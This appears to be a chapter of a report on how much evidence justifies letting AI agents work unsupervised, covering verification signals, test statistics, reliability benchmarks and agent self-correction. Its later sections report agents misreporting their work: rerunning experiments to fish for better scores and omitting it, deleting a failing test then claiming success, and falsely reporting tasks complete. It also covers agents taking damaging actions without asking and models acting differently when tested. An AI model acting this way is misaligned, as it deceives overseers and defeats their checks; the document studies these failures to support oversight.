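The quality of the evidence also depends on how a result can be checked. Ding and colleagues call this the verification signal and argue that autonomy levels depend on its strength. They rank signals in eight steps by whether passing the check means the claim is true and how hard it is for an agent to pass without being right. From strongest to weakest, the signals are software that checks every step of a mathematical proof; executable tests; physical measurements and simulators; citations to sources; scores from learned models; human experts;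 weak signals such as agreement between agents; and a model's judgment of its own work.

The ladder's order is debatable outside research. It puts human judgment below citations, yet a clerk who phones a supplier on a number the company already holds is a much stronger check against fraud than a citation to a document the fraudster supplied. Ding and colleagues rank human judgment lower because an agent can mislead a person, which is a fair concern when the clerk only reads what the agent has written.

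They also point out that one system can make claims at several levels. The bank's records can show whether the invoice agent sent £3,500, but the claim that the supplier's email about a new bank account was genuine may depend entirely on the agent's judgment. A report that combines the two claims can look thoroughly checked when only the payment was. Ding and colleagues see this as a recurring failure in research on AI scientists.

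Nine of the 24 research systems reached a "closed loop", in which the results of one step determine the next. In seven of these, an internal score or something similar drove the loop, with no outside check on whether the science was right. An eighth system's developers claimed a closed loop but gave no evidence of the mechanism. Only CAMEO, a materials research system that predates language-model agents, used physical measurements to choose its next experiment. These counts are rough, because a second coder who read only the abstracts for ten of the systems agreed with the first about the autonomy level of only five.

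An agent can operate autonomously without verification. Most of the systems that Ding and colleagues placed at the highest level that any system reached had no external check in the loop. Their claim that autonomy depends on verification makes more sense as advice about how much autonomy to grant. People need logs and monitoring to see what an agent does, and they need a reliable way to judge whether it was right. Monitoring can have blind spots, and methods for judging work beyond the judge's own expertise can give confident wrong answers. Ding and colleagues conclude that an agent should get only as much autonomy as the weaker of monitoring and judgment can support.

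### Checking outputs and checking the process

The auditor who looked at 100 payments was checking outputs. The essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* distinguishes this from checking the process that produces them. To find out whether a solar cell works, a buyer can check its output by measuring how much electricity it generates. The buyer can also trust the process because of the maker's record or the principles behind the design.

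Checking an output can settle an individual case, sometimes conclusively. If someone claims to have found the two prime factors of a number, anyone can multiply them to see whether they give that number, however clever or dishonest the source. Few real tasks are so easy to check. According to the essay, an extremely capable system might build a solar cell that passes the buyer's tests and still doesn't work. The invoice company could have a simpler version of this problem today if the clerk checks a payment only against documents that the agent selected, because the check then partly depends on the agent.

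Even a perfect output check covers only the outputs it is applied to. If a person or a separate system checks every payment before it goes out, the agent is supervised. Running it unsupervised requires confidence in payments that won't be checked, so the evidence has to be about the process that produces them. That evidence can support an expected error rate, but it can't show that any particular payment is correct, and it applies only while the process stays the same.

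Checking only an agent's outputs can miss faults in the process that produced them. Ding and colleagues cite evaluations of AI research systems that wrote polished papers, where the failures were visible only in the code and logs. They also describe an experiment by Wang and Wang (2026) in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. The agent never fully completed a task, because many different internal faults could produce the same visible result and the feedback couldn't identify which one was responsible. The work began to converge on a solution again once the code was visible.

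An agent's explanation of its own process is a limited check on that process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that the reasoning an agent writes down between actions may not faithfully explain the computation behind those actions. The company should therefore give more weight to a log of what the agent searched for and what it sent to the bank than to its explanation of why it did so.

Most good evidence combines the two approaches. The 100 payments the auditor checked can support a conclusion about the process if the auditor chose them at random, the agent could not tell which ones would be checked, and the company keeps using the same version under similar conditions. Otherwise, they show only that those 100 payments were correct.

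If the harness automatically blocks every second payment for the same invoice, the company can treat that rule as part of version v and test the agent with it in place. But the company then has to keep the rule. If an engineer later removes it to speed up payments, the old results no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

### Proof that the agent acted

Some researchers use "verified" differently, to mean that an action really came from the agent. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the host, meaning whoever controls the computers on which an agent runs. A host can swap the model, alter its outputs or publish only the flattering ones. The paper reports that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain.

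Grigor and colleagues use an identity document to specify an agent's configuration and the kind of proof each component must provide. Each output comes with a proof that an outsider can check. Even a malicious host shouldn't be able to make the outsider accept an output inconsistent with the declared configuration. The researchers built a trading agent that proves the origin of each decision. Their main method for private services typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary request.

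A proof of this kind would show that the invoice agent, and not a dishonest employee, ordered a payment. It wouldn't show that the payment was right, because the proof would be just as valid if the agent had misread a forged invoice.

The two kinds of verification can still support each other. Test evidence applies to a particular version of the agent, and authentication could help show that the version running is the one the auditors tested. But Grigor and colleagues assume that outside services, including the one that runs the model, behave as specified. If that service quietly replaced the model, the proofs might not reveal it. They also say that they have achieved authentication but not full independence from the host, which can still delay or suppress the agent's output.

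### Is verification part of autonomy?

Grigor and colleagues come close to making verification part of the definition of autonomy. They describe today's agents as autonomous "only in name" because hosts control them and nobody can independently verify their autonomy. But host control and the lack of verification are separate problems. A host that overrides an agent's decisions makes it less autonomous, but if the host never interferes, the agent acts independently whether or not anyone can prove it.

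The main objection to putting verification in the definition is that it excludes the most dangerous agents, those that run unsupervised without having been tested. If a regulator required companies to register their autonomous agents, a company that let an untested invoice agent make payments alone would not have to register it, while a competitor that had spent months testing its agent would. This would give companies a reason not to test their agents.

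Evidence can also change while the agent stays the same. If the auditors discovered that half their test invoices were also in the agent's instructions as worked examples, the test results would become much weaker evidence, but the agent would go on paying invoices exactly as before. It would be odd to say that it had stopped being autonomous.

*Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (2025) discusses whether trustworthiness is an intrinsic property, like height, or a relational one, like tallness, which a person can lose by joining a basketball team. Verification is relational in a similar way, because it depends on the available evidence and the standard people have set as well as on the agent. An agent's failure rate also depends partly on its circumstances, since a new kind of forgery can raise it without any change to the agent. But the failure rate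 can rise before anyone knows, whereas verification depends on what people have good reason to believe.

*What is it to solve the alignment problem?* draws the same distinction by defining verification as justified confidence that a system has some property. A system can have the property without anyone being in a position to know it. The essay calls relying on such a system a "cross-your-fingers" strategy. The company would have been reckless to rely on our untested invoice agent even if the agent turned out to be excellent.

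Verification is arguably a condition for permission rather than part of autonomy itself. This view fits Sifakis's *Autonomous Systems* (2018), which defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of goals by its own means, without human intervention, while adapting to changes around it. The definition has five elements: perceiving the environment, building a model of it, choosing goals, planning and adapting behaviour. A thermostat doesn't qualify because it follows a fixed rule for a fixed goal, and thorough testing wouldn't change that. Sifakis treats whether people should trust an autonomous system as a separate question that requires its own evidence.

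This reply is convincing, and it means that verified unsupervised operation differs in kind from the other three senses of "autonomous". Capability, permission and actual use can each make an agent more or less autonomous, whereas verification concerns how good the case is for letting it operate unsupervised.

Buyers may take "autonomous" as a promise that a product is safe to leave alone, which is a practical reason to reserve the word for verified agents. This stricter definition would stop companies from selling untested agents as autonomous. The concern is reasonable, but a more direct remedy is to make sellers state which version they have verified, for which tasks, under which conditions and to what error rate. The word could then still describe untested agents.

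## How much testing would show that an agent can be left alone?

The invoice company has decided that its agent may mishandle at most 1 invoice in 1,000, and it wants to be 95% confident that the agent meets this limit. Those two numbers determine how many invoices it must test the agent on. The calculation is short, but it relies on assumptions that often don't hold for agents.

### Counting clean trials

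Suppose the agent's true error rate is ε, the highest the company will accept. It gets each invoice right with probability 1 − ε. If the invoices are independent, it gets n of them right in a row with probability (1 − ε)^n. The company wants an agent this bad to pass by luck at most 5% of the time. With δ for that 5%, it needs (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

At 95% confidence, a limit of 1 wrong payment in 100 requires 299 trials without an error, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995. The required number is close to 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times as strict needs about ten times as many trials. Raising the confidence to 99% has a smaller effect, increasing the 2,995 trials to 4,603.

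At 800 invoices a month, 2,995 invoices is nearly four months of work. The auditor who checked 100 payments and found no errors could rule out an error rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%.

If the agent makes mistakes during the test, the company needs a longer one:

| Errors during the test | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 100 | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
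| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans for 2,995 trials with no errors, sees one error, and extends the test to 4,742 trials in the hope of seeing no more. An agent exactly at the limit then gets two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Requiring zero errors also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would process 2,995 invoices without a mistake only 22% of the time. If the company allowed up to two errors in 6,294 invoices, the same agent would pass 39% of the time. A fair test of a good agent can therefore be much longer than the minimum.

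### Why test-driving wasn't enough for cars

The classic use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from RAND, an American research organisation. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years.

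That is the best case. If the cars did kill people at about the human rate, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or around 400 years with the same fleet. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time. Safer cars would need even more miles of testing, because there would be fewer failures to count.

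Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't show that the cars were safe before they went on sale, at least for deaths. Crashes and injuries are much more common, so a few million miles could be enough to assess those. Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that the figures hold only if the cars face the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. For example, a million miles on dry motorways would be weak evidence of safety on icy streets.

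The invoice company can test more easily, because it can run many copies of the agent at once on old invoices overnight, without sending any money. Working out the right answer for each invoice is probably the main expense. But even parallel testing is impractical for the strictest standards. Sifakis's example of a safety-critical system that may fail about once in 100 million hours would need some 300 million hours of testing without a failure, which would take a thousand copies running continuously 34 years.

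### How success shrinks over long work

An agent that rarely gets an invoice wrong can still be likely to make a mistake over a month. If it gets 99.9% of invoices right, it has about a 45% chance of handling a month's 800 invoices without an error.

How much this matters depends on whether the pieces of work affect each other. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems are separate. The month's payments are mostly separate too, since one wrong payment leaves the other 799 correct. But when an agent reconciles a year's accounts, a mistake in January can make the final balance wrong.

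For connected work, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. The agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in the minutes a human would need for the work. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and it also describes radioactive decay. An agent's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, then works like a half-life. If T50 is that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

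S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

and the longest task the agent completes with probability p is

T(p) = T50 × ln(1/p) / ln 2

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The middle column below applies the formula to an agent with a 10-hour horizon. The last column uses a revised model that Ord came to prefer.

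| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |

Ord compared the constant-hazard curve with METR's data by eye and judged that it fitted roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR's 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close given the noise. But across models, an early version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), put 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of 50% horizons, whereas the formula predicts about a third.

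The gap is wider for a later model. METR's March 2026 analysis gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would be 3.9 hours.

By then Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, had changed his mind. A new analysis of METR's data found that agents are most likely to fail early, and that the risk falls for those that keep going. The revised model adds a number k:

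S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls over time. The values for AI agents cluster around 0.6, while the value for humans is about 0.37. Compared with the original model, this model predicts higher success rates for agents on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and lower rates on shorter tasks, which are the tasks a company would want to delegate.

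Constant hazard can fail in another way when agents use tools. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve benchmark studies of agents that work with satellite images and maps. On one benchmark, agents succeeded 100% of the time when a task needed one tool, but only about 32 to 70% of the time when it needed ten. A constant chance of failure per step can't produce that pattern, because an agent that never failed at one step would never fail at ten. On another benchmark, 56% of the errors came from putting the steps together, often by giving a tool the wrong earlier result, so testing each step separately would miss them.

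Nobody knows which curve is right at high success rates. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Ord's revised one, but their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. Ord calls these 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 50% horizon is also uncertain, with Cotra giving a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Even assuming a constant hazard rate, that range implies a 99% horizon of anywhere from 5 minutes to nearly an hour.

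Researchers also disagree about 80% horizons. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty and estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long for a randomly chosen task. A statistician who works with METR replied that his similar model had given horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in rough estimates of human working times as real differences in difficulty.

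Agents also occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial. One of the alternative curves METR tried therefore caps success at 99.5%, a figure loosely based on how often people slip on trivial tasks. If such a cap existed, the agent could not meet a limit of 1 error in 1,000 on any task, however short, without some further check. The conversion is useful for seeing how quickly stricter requirements shorten the tasks an agent can do, but to decide whether to delegate, the company should test whether the agent reaches the required success rate on the company's own tasks, at the length it needs.

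### Has reliability kept pace with capability?

Most benchmarks report how often an agent succeeds, usually from a single run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability separately. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), they defined twelve metrics for four dimensions of reliability taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

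| Dimension | What the metrics cover | A failure by the invoice agent, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources | It pays an invoice on one run and rejects the same invoice on the next |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | It stops checking deliveries when the clerk rephrases the request |
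| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | It reports 95% confidence in payments that are right 70% of the time |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the harm is | It pays a supplier the wrong amount |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. The agents attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

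For consistency of outcome, they used the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails. It scores 0.36 if four runs out of five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed on some runs of tasks they could solve on others. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded the instructions.

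Newer models estimated their overall chance of success more accurately, but their confidence scores were not always better at distinguishing successes from failures. On GAIA, the scores of some of the most recent models were worse at this than those of earlier models. If the invoice company's agent reports 90% confidence in every payment and gets 90% of them right, its confidence is accurate on average but useless for choosing which payments a clerk should check.

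Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and most violations were minor or moderate. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

In this study, reliability did not keep pace with capability, but that result depends partly on what the score includes. An agent that checks the order before the delivery record on Monday, and does the reverse on Tuesday, loses points for consistency even if it pays correctly both times. That variation makes an audit harder, but the company might not mind it. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. On τ-bench, it kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

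Newer models have arrived since. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks taken from the work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that led Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard the group expects of its employees. The test measured quality rather than repeatability, but it is another case where a top capability score did not mean that people could accept the work as it was.

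### Succeeding every time

A stricter measure, pass^k, counts an agent as successful only if it succeeds on all of k repeated runs. Pass@k instead measures the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass@k suits danger thresholds, but the invoice company needs pass^k.

If an agent succeeds on c out of n runs of a task, Angelidis and colleagues estimate pass^k as the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

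pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the invoice agent handles a difficult invoice correctly on 8 runs out of 10. There are 120 ways to choose three of those runs, and 56 of them contain no failure, so pass^3 is 47%. Every group of three contains at least one success, so pass@3 for the same ten runs is 100%.

The score also distinguishes agents with the same average success rate. One agent might always succeed on 80% of tasks and always fail on the rest, while another has an 80% chance of success on every task. The first agent's pass^5 is 80% and the second's is 33%. The first agent is easier to manage if the company can recognise the tasks that agent always fails and give them to a clerk.

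Benchmark developers could report pass^k if they repeated their tests, but few do. Of the twelve benchmarks that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed, only one included repeated runs. On that benchmark, the scores of two of the eight pairs of neighbouring agents in the ranking differed by less than the variation between runs, so a single run could easily have reversed the order within either pair.

Even so, a few repeats provide little evidence about any one task. If an agent succeeds five times out of five, its true success rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence.

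### What breaks the arithmetic

The formula for clean trials assumes that testers recognise every error. If they miss half of the agent's mistakes, its true error rate could be twice the limit they think they have established. The choice of what to score can make a large difference. Angelidis and colleagues report that, on the same 2,000 queries, one agent framework completed 79.7% of tasks but made the correct tool calls only 25.4% of the time. A company that counted every completed payment as a success would similarly miss payments that were completed incorrectly.

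The trials also have to be independent. Running 299 invoices ten times each produces 2,990 attempts, but if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given invoice, they are worth no more than 299. For cases in between, a rough correction is

effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per invoice and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same invoice. With ρ at 0.1, a value that METR assumed in one of its alternative models, 2,990 attempts are worth about 1,570. The correlation may well be higher, since GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of METR's tasks near its time horizon. More invoices are better than more repeats.

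Different cases can also fail for the same reason. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank in "shadow mode", where its decisions had no effect. The agent processed 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule removed the accents from Vietnamese names. Even without the misses, 27 correct cases would have been compatible with an error rate of about 10%. The same fault can also affect every customer whose name has accents, and testing the agent on other customers wouldn't reveal it.

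Even a large test can miss rare events. If 1 invoice in 2,000 is a forgery, a random sample of 2,995 has a 22% chance of containing none, so the agent could pass without facing the case that worries the company most. The company can avoid this by testing forgeries separately. Catching all 299 forgeries in such a test would show that the agent misses fewer than 1 in 100 of them.

But the 299 forgeries cover only the tricks the testers thought of. Rabanser and colleagues left hostile inputs out of their study. Testing an agent against such inputs means paying skilled people to attack it, and the result depends on their skill and how long they try.

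Ordinary changes in the work can also invalidate a test result. Suppose the agent mishandles 0.05% of domestic invoices and 2% of foreign ones. When foreign invoices are 1% of the total, its overall error rate is about 1 in 1,400, which is within the company's limit. If the company finds new suppliers abroad and that share grows to 10%, the error rate rises to about 1 in 400, although the agent hasn't changed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so good test results can overstate how well they will behave in use.

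It is hard to know whether a test covers everything it should. Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of having a language model write test scenarios for banks, insurers and other regulated businesses. The best method's scenarios covered 48.3% of 125 legal requirements. They also planted 25 faults in agents, and no method's scenarios exposed more than 57% of them on average. An agent could pass every scenario without being tested on about half of the rules it is supposed to follow.

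Finally, evidence goes out of date when the agent changes. Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate tied to one version of the code, the model and the formal description of the business rules, which becomes void if any of them changes. This is strict, because many changes are harmless, but it is hard to tell which ones are without testing again. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In that time the invoice company would receive 2,000 invoices, about 1,000 fewer than it needs to finish its test on live work alone. It could keep the old model for as long as the provider offers it, or test each new version on a large store of past invoices. But if its engineers repeatedly adjust the agent until it passes on those invoices, they will need new ones for the final test.

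### What other evidence can add

Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of new trials needed. Suppose an earlier version of the agent handled 1,000 invoices without an error. If the company treats that record as fully relevant to the new version, it needs about 1,995 more clean trials instead of 2,995. If it gives the old record half weight, it needs about 2,495. A statistician can formalise this with a prior distribution, which describes what the company believes about the error rate before the test. But the mathematics can't determine how relevant the old record is, and if the update introduced a new fault, the record may not be relevant at all.

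Releasing an agent in stages gives the company evidence from real conditions while limiting the damage the agent can do. Angelidis and colleagues propose five stages for agents that map disasters. The agent first takes a benchmark. It then works through archived emergencies, where testers can compare its maps with those that analysts delivered at the time. In the third stage, it runs in shadow mode during live events. Next, its maps go through the normal quality checks before anyone uses them. In the last stage, it works alone, but only on tasks where errors do little harm, and it loses that permission if its performance drifts.

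The same approach would suit the invoice agent. A clerk would catch its mistakes in the early stages, and each mistake would still count in the statistics. However, releasing the agent in stages doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. A month of 800 payments without a mistake supports an upper limit of about 1 in 270 on the error rate. If the company removes the clerk then, it is accepting that limit or relying on other evidence.

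A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can combine the different kinds of evidence. Tuan and Sanyal observe that simulation provides statistical confidence, not a guarantee, and they rank live monitoring and mathematical proof above it. The company can rely on proof where one is possible and use tests for everything else.

A safety case can also replace one large test with several smaller ones. Suppose the company wants at most 1 forgery in 5,000 to result in a payment. Testing the whole system would take 14,978 forgeries without a failure. Instead, the company could show that the agent misses at most 1 forgery in 50 and that a separate check of the supplier's bank account misses at most 1 in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 5,000. Showing both with 95% joint confidence takes 183 trials of the agent and 368 of the bank check, or 551 in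 total, all without a failure.

The saving depends on the two checks failing independently. A fraudster who has changed the supplier's details in the company's records could defeat both at once. Multiplying their failure rates is even less safe if the second check is the same model reading the same invoice again, because it may repeat its mistake.

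## Can an agent find and correct its own errors?

An agent's mistakes cost the company little while a clerk checks every payment, but once the clerk stops, the agent or the software around it has to catch them. This matters most in long tasks, where one mistake can spoil everything that follows. If an agent makes a mistake in 2% of its steps, it will complete 50 steps without one only 36% of the time. If it makes mistakes at the same rate but finds and corrects 80% of them as it goes, it will finish with none uncorrected 82% of the time.

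### Four steps to a correction

Suppose the invoice agent pays £4,200 for 60 chairs when only 50 arrived, because it looked at the delivery record for a different order. To put this right, it has to do four things:

1. Detect the error. The bank accepted the payment, so nothing signals a problem until the agent compares the sum with the right delivery record.
2. Find the cause. If the agent decides that it misread the invoice total, it will probably pick the wrong delivery record again next time.
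3. Repair the error without new damage. The agent should claim back £700. If it deletes the payment from the ledger and sends £3,500 afresh, the supplier will have £7,700.
4. Recognise when to stop or hand over. If the supplier insists that it delivered 60 chairs, the company's records can't settle the matter and the agent should tell the clerk.

An agent can be good at one of these and bad at the next, so a single "self-correction" score would hide a lot.

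### Agents often don't check

In 2023, researchers found that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. This limitation matters much less for current agents because they can get outside feedback themselves, by running the code they have written, opening the web page they have built or checking with the bank that a transfer went through. An agent still has to make these checks, and make them at the right time.

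Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often a coding agent did this in 45 real working sessions between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and examined the 893 episodes in which the agent changed code. They counted an episode as unverified if the agent made no independent check after its last edit. Earlier checks didn't count, since the last edit may have broken something that had worked.

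After correction for classifier errors, an estimated 23.4% of episodes ended unverified (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 35.7%). The agent's own to-do lists were even less reliable. It marked 322 items as complete after editing, 57.8% of them without a check in between.

An unverified change may still be correct, and the developer may have tested it later. All the sessions also came from one workstation, whose owner audited the classifier, so the unverified share could be quite different elsewhere. The share also depends on what counts as a check. An early version of the classifier put it at 42.1% because it missed the informal checks that this agent mostly used. Running the changed program accounted for 40.3% of all checks, and formal tests for only 4.5%. Running a payment program can reveal a crash, but it may not reveal that the program pays for ten missing chairs.

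Agents can also overlook a failed action. In the same sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never took effect. An agent that doesn't read the result of the edit will build on a change that isn't there.

### Judging its own work

An agent may check its own work and still miss its errors. In the November tests on Epoch AI's own work, Hong found that models relied on their first attempts at research tasks, which alone doesn't prove that they couldn't have improved on those attempts. Hong's more worrying finding was that the models preferred their own output to better work by humans. An agent with that preference could write a better second draft and then discard it.

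Greater capability doesn't seem to reduce the bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones did not favour their own work less, and sometimes favoured it more. A strong model's work may deserve a high mark, but Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which models scored their own text higher than human annotators did. The effect grew with a model's ability to recognise its own writing.

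This bias matters less when the check has a definite answer. The invoice agent may rate its own letter to a supplier too highly, but the bias has little effect when the agent checks whether two invoice numbers match.

### Wrong causes and false repairs

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a clear case of failed diagnosis from an October round of the Epoch AI tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on how much text they could generate too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. The invoice agent would make the same kind of mistake if its search for delivery records broke and it reported that a fifth of suppliers had stopped delivering.

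Agents look strongest at repair, provided that something outside them decides whether the repair worked. Ghanem recounts the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which AI systems had to find and fix security flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those. So they repaired a little under 60% of the planted flaws, which is impressive, but they had no accepted patch for about a third of the flaws they found. The flaws were in other people's code, so the contest did not test whether the systems could find faults in their own work.

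Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a similar advantage, because the agents could rely on safety benchmarks and didn't have to judge their own work. They had to reduce faults such as deception and flattery in another model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, measured the result on the benchmarks and tried again. The agents revised their work very effectively. Across ten kinds of fault, the best of their methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also held on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against.

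An agent's score is less useful if the agent controls how it reaches and reports that score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. When the models struggled, they repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Researchers then had to check every result themselves, although self-correction was supposed to save them that work.

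*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found a similar problem in ordinary programming. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the 8,600 real coding sessions studied. In one session, an agent converting a set of tests to a new format deleted a test that kept failing, then reported the conversion as complete. Its written reasoning mentioned the failing test, so it had detected the problem, but it removed the evidence instead of fixing it. An agent that can edit its own checks also needs a separate set that it can't access.

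### Knowing when to hand over

An agent cannot repair every error, and when it cannot, it needs to stop in time. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) puts the ability to stop in time at the middle of a six-level scale of autonomy, adapted from the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the agent does | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 No autonomy | Follows a fixed routine | A factory arm that repeats its motions even if the part is missing |
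| L1 Support | Supports what a person is doing | A grammar checker whose corrections the user accepts or ignores |
| L2 Occasional autonomy | Acts alone on well-defined sub-tasks | A robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles |
| L3 Limited autonomy | Acts alone in some conditions and decides when to return control | A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
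| L4 Full autonomy under constraints | Acts alone continuously, though a person can override it | A warehouse robot on a fenced site |
| L5 Full autonomy | Acts alone in all conditions | A digital agronomist that plans and runs planting and harvest |

The surgical robot reaches L3 because it detects when it should no longer handle a situation, even though it could carry on stitching. A vacuum that stops because it is stuck has not reached L3, since it has stopped only because it cannot continue.

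The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) fell short of this standard. They had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The paper places the agents at L2 because they could send email or manage files on their own but could not reliably tell when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owners.

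One agent trying to keep a piece of information confidential had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program. It misjudged what it could do, made a damaging repair, didn't properly confirm that the information was gone, and didn't ask anyone. In several other cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed that they hadn't.

The agents readily asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act alone and they could have planned the work themselves. But they failed to ask before doing serious damage, so counting how often an agent pauses is a poor test of L3. The study can't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for them and the software had bugs. Its agents ran on models from early 2026, and newer models may do better. But the agents in the study had unrestricted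 access to their computers, some with administrator rights, which is far more freedom than L2 judgment justifies.

Sometimes the error is in the instruction. If the clerk tells the invoice agent to pay a bill today and the goods haven't arrived, carrying out the order perfectly would be a mistake. Mirsky wants agents to compare an instruction, and the plan behind it, with their standing goals. If there is a conflict, the agent should suggest an alternative, ask for clarification or, if necessary, refuse. The invoice agent only needs to hold the payment and ask. Mirsky also imagines an L4 robot breaking through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. An agent that can't reliably recognise its own errors shouldn't have that much freedom, because it may be wrong about the fire.

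### Who should do the checking

The company could check the agent's payments with the same model, a different model, or tests with fixed answers. Ghanem argued in July 2026 that these options differ in how independent the checker's failures are from the agent's, and that organisations seldom measure this.

Ghanem is concerned about software that one family of models writes, defends and attacks to test it. A model learns from its training data what normal code looks like. If an insecure pattern was common in that data, the model may write it, pass it in review because it looks normal, and fail to test for it. Each stage produces a clean report, but all the reports depend on the same assumption about what normal code looks like. Hiring separate teams or companies doesn't help if they all use the same model. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis, since nobody has yet measured all three roles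 together.

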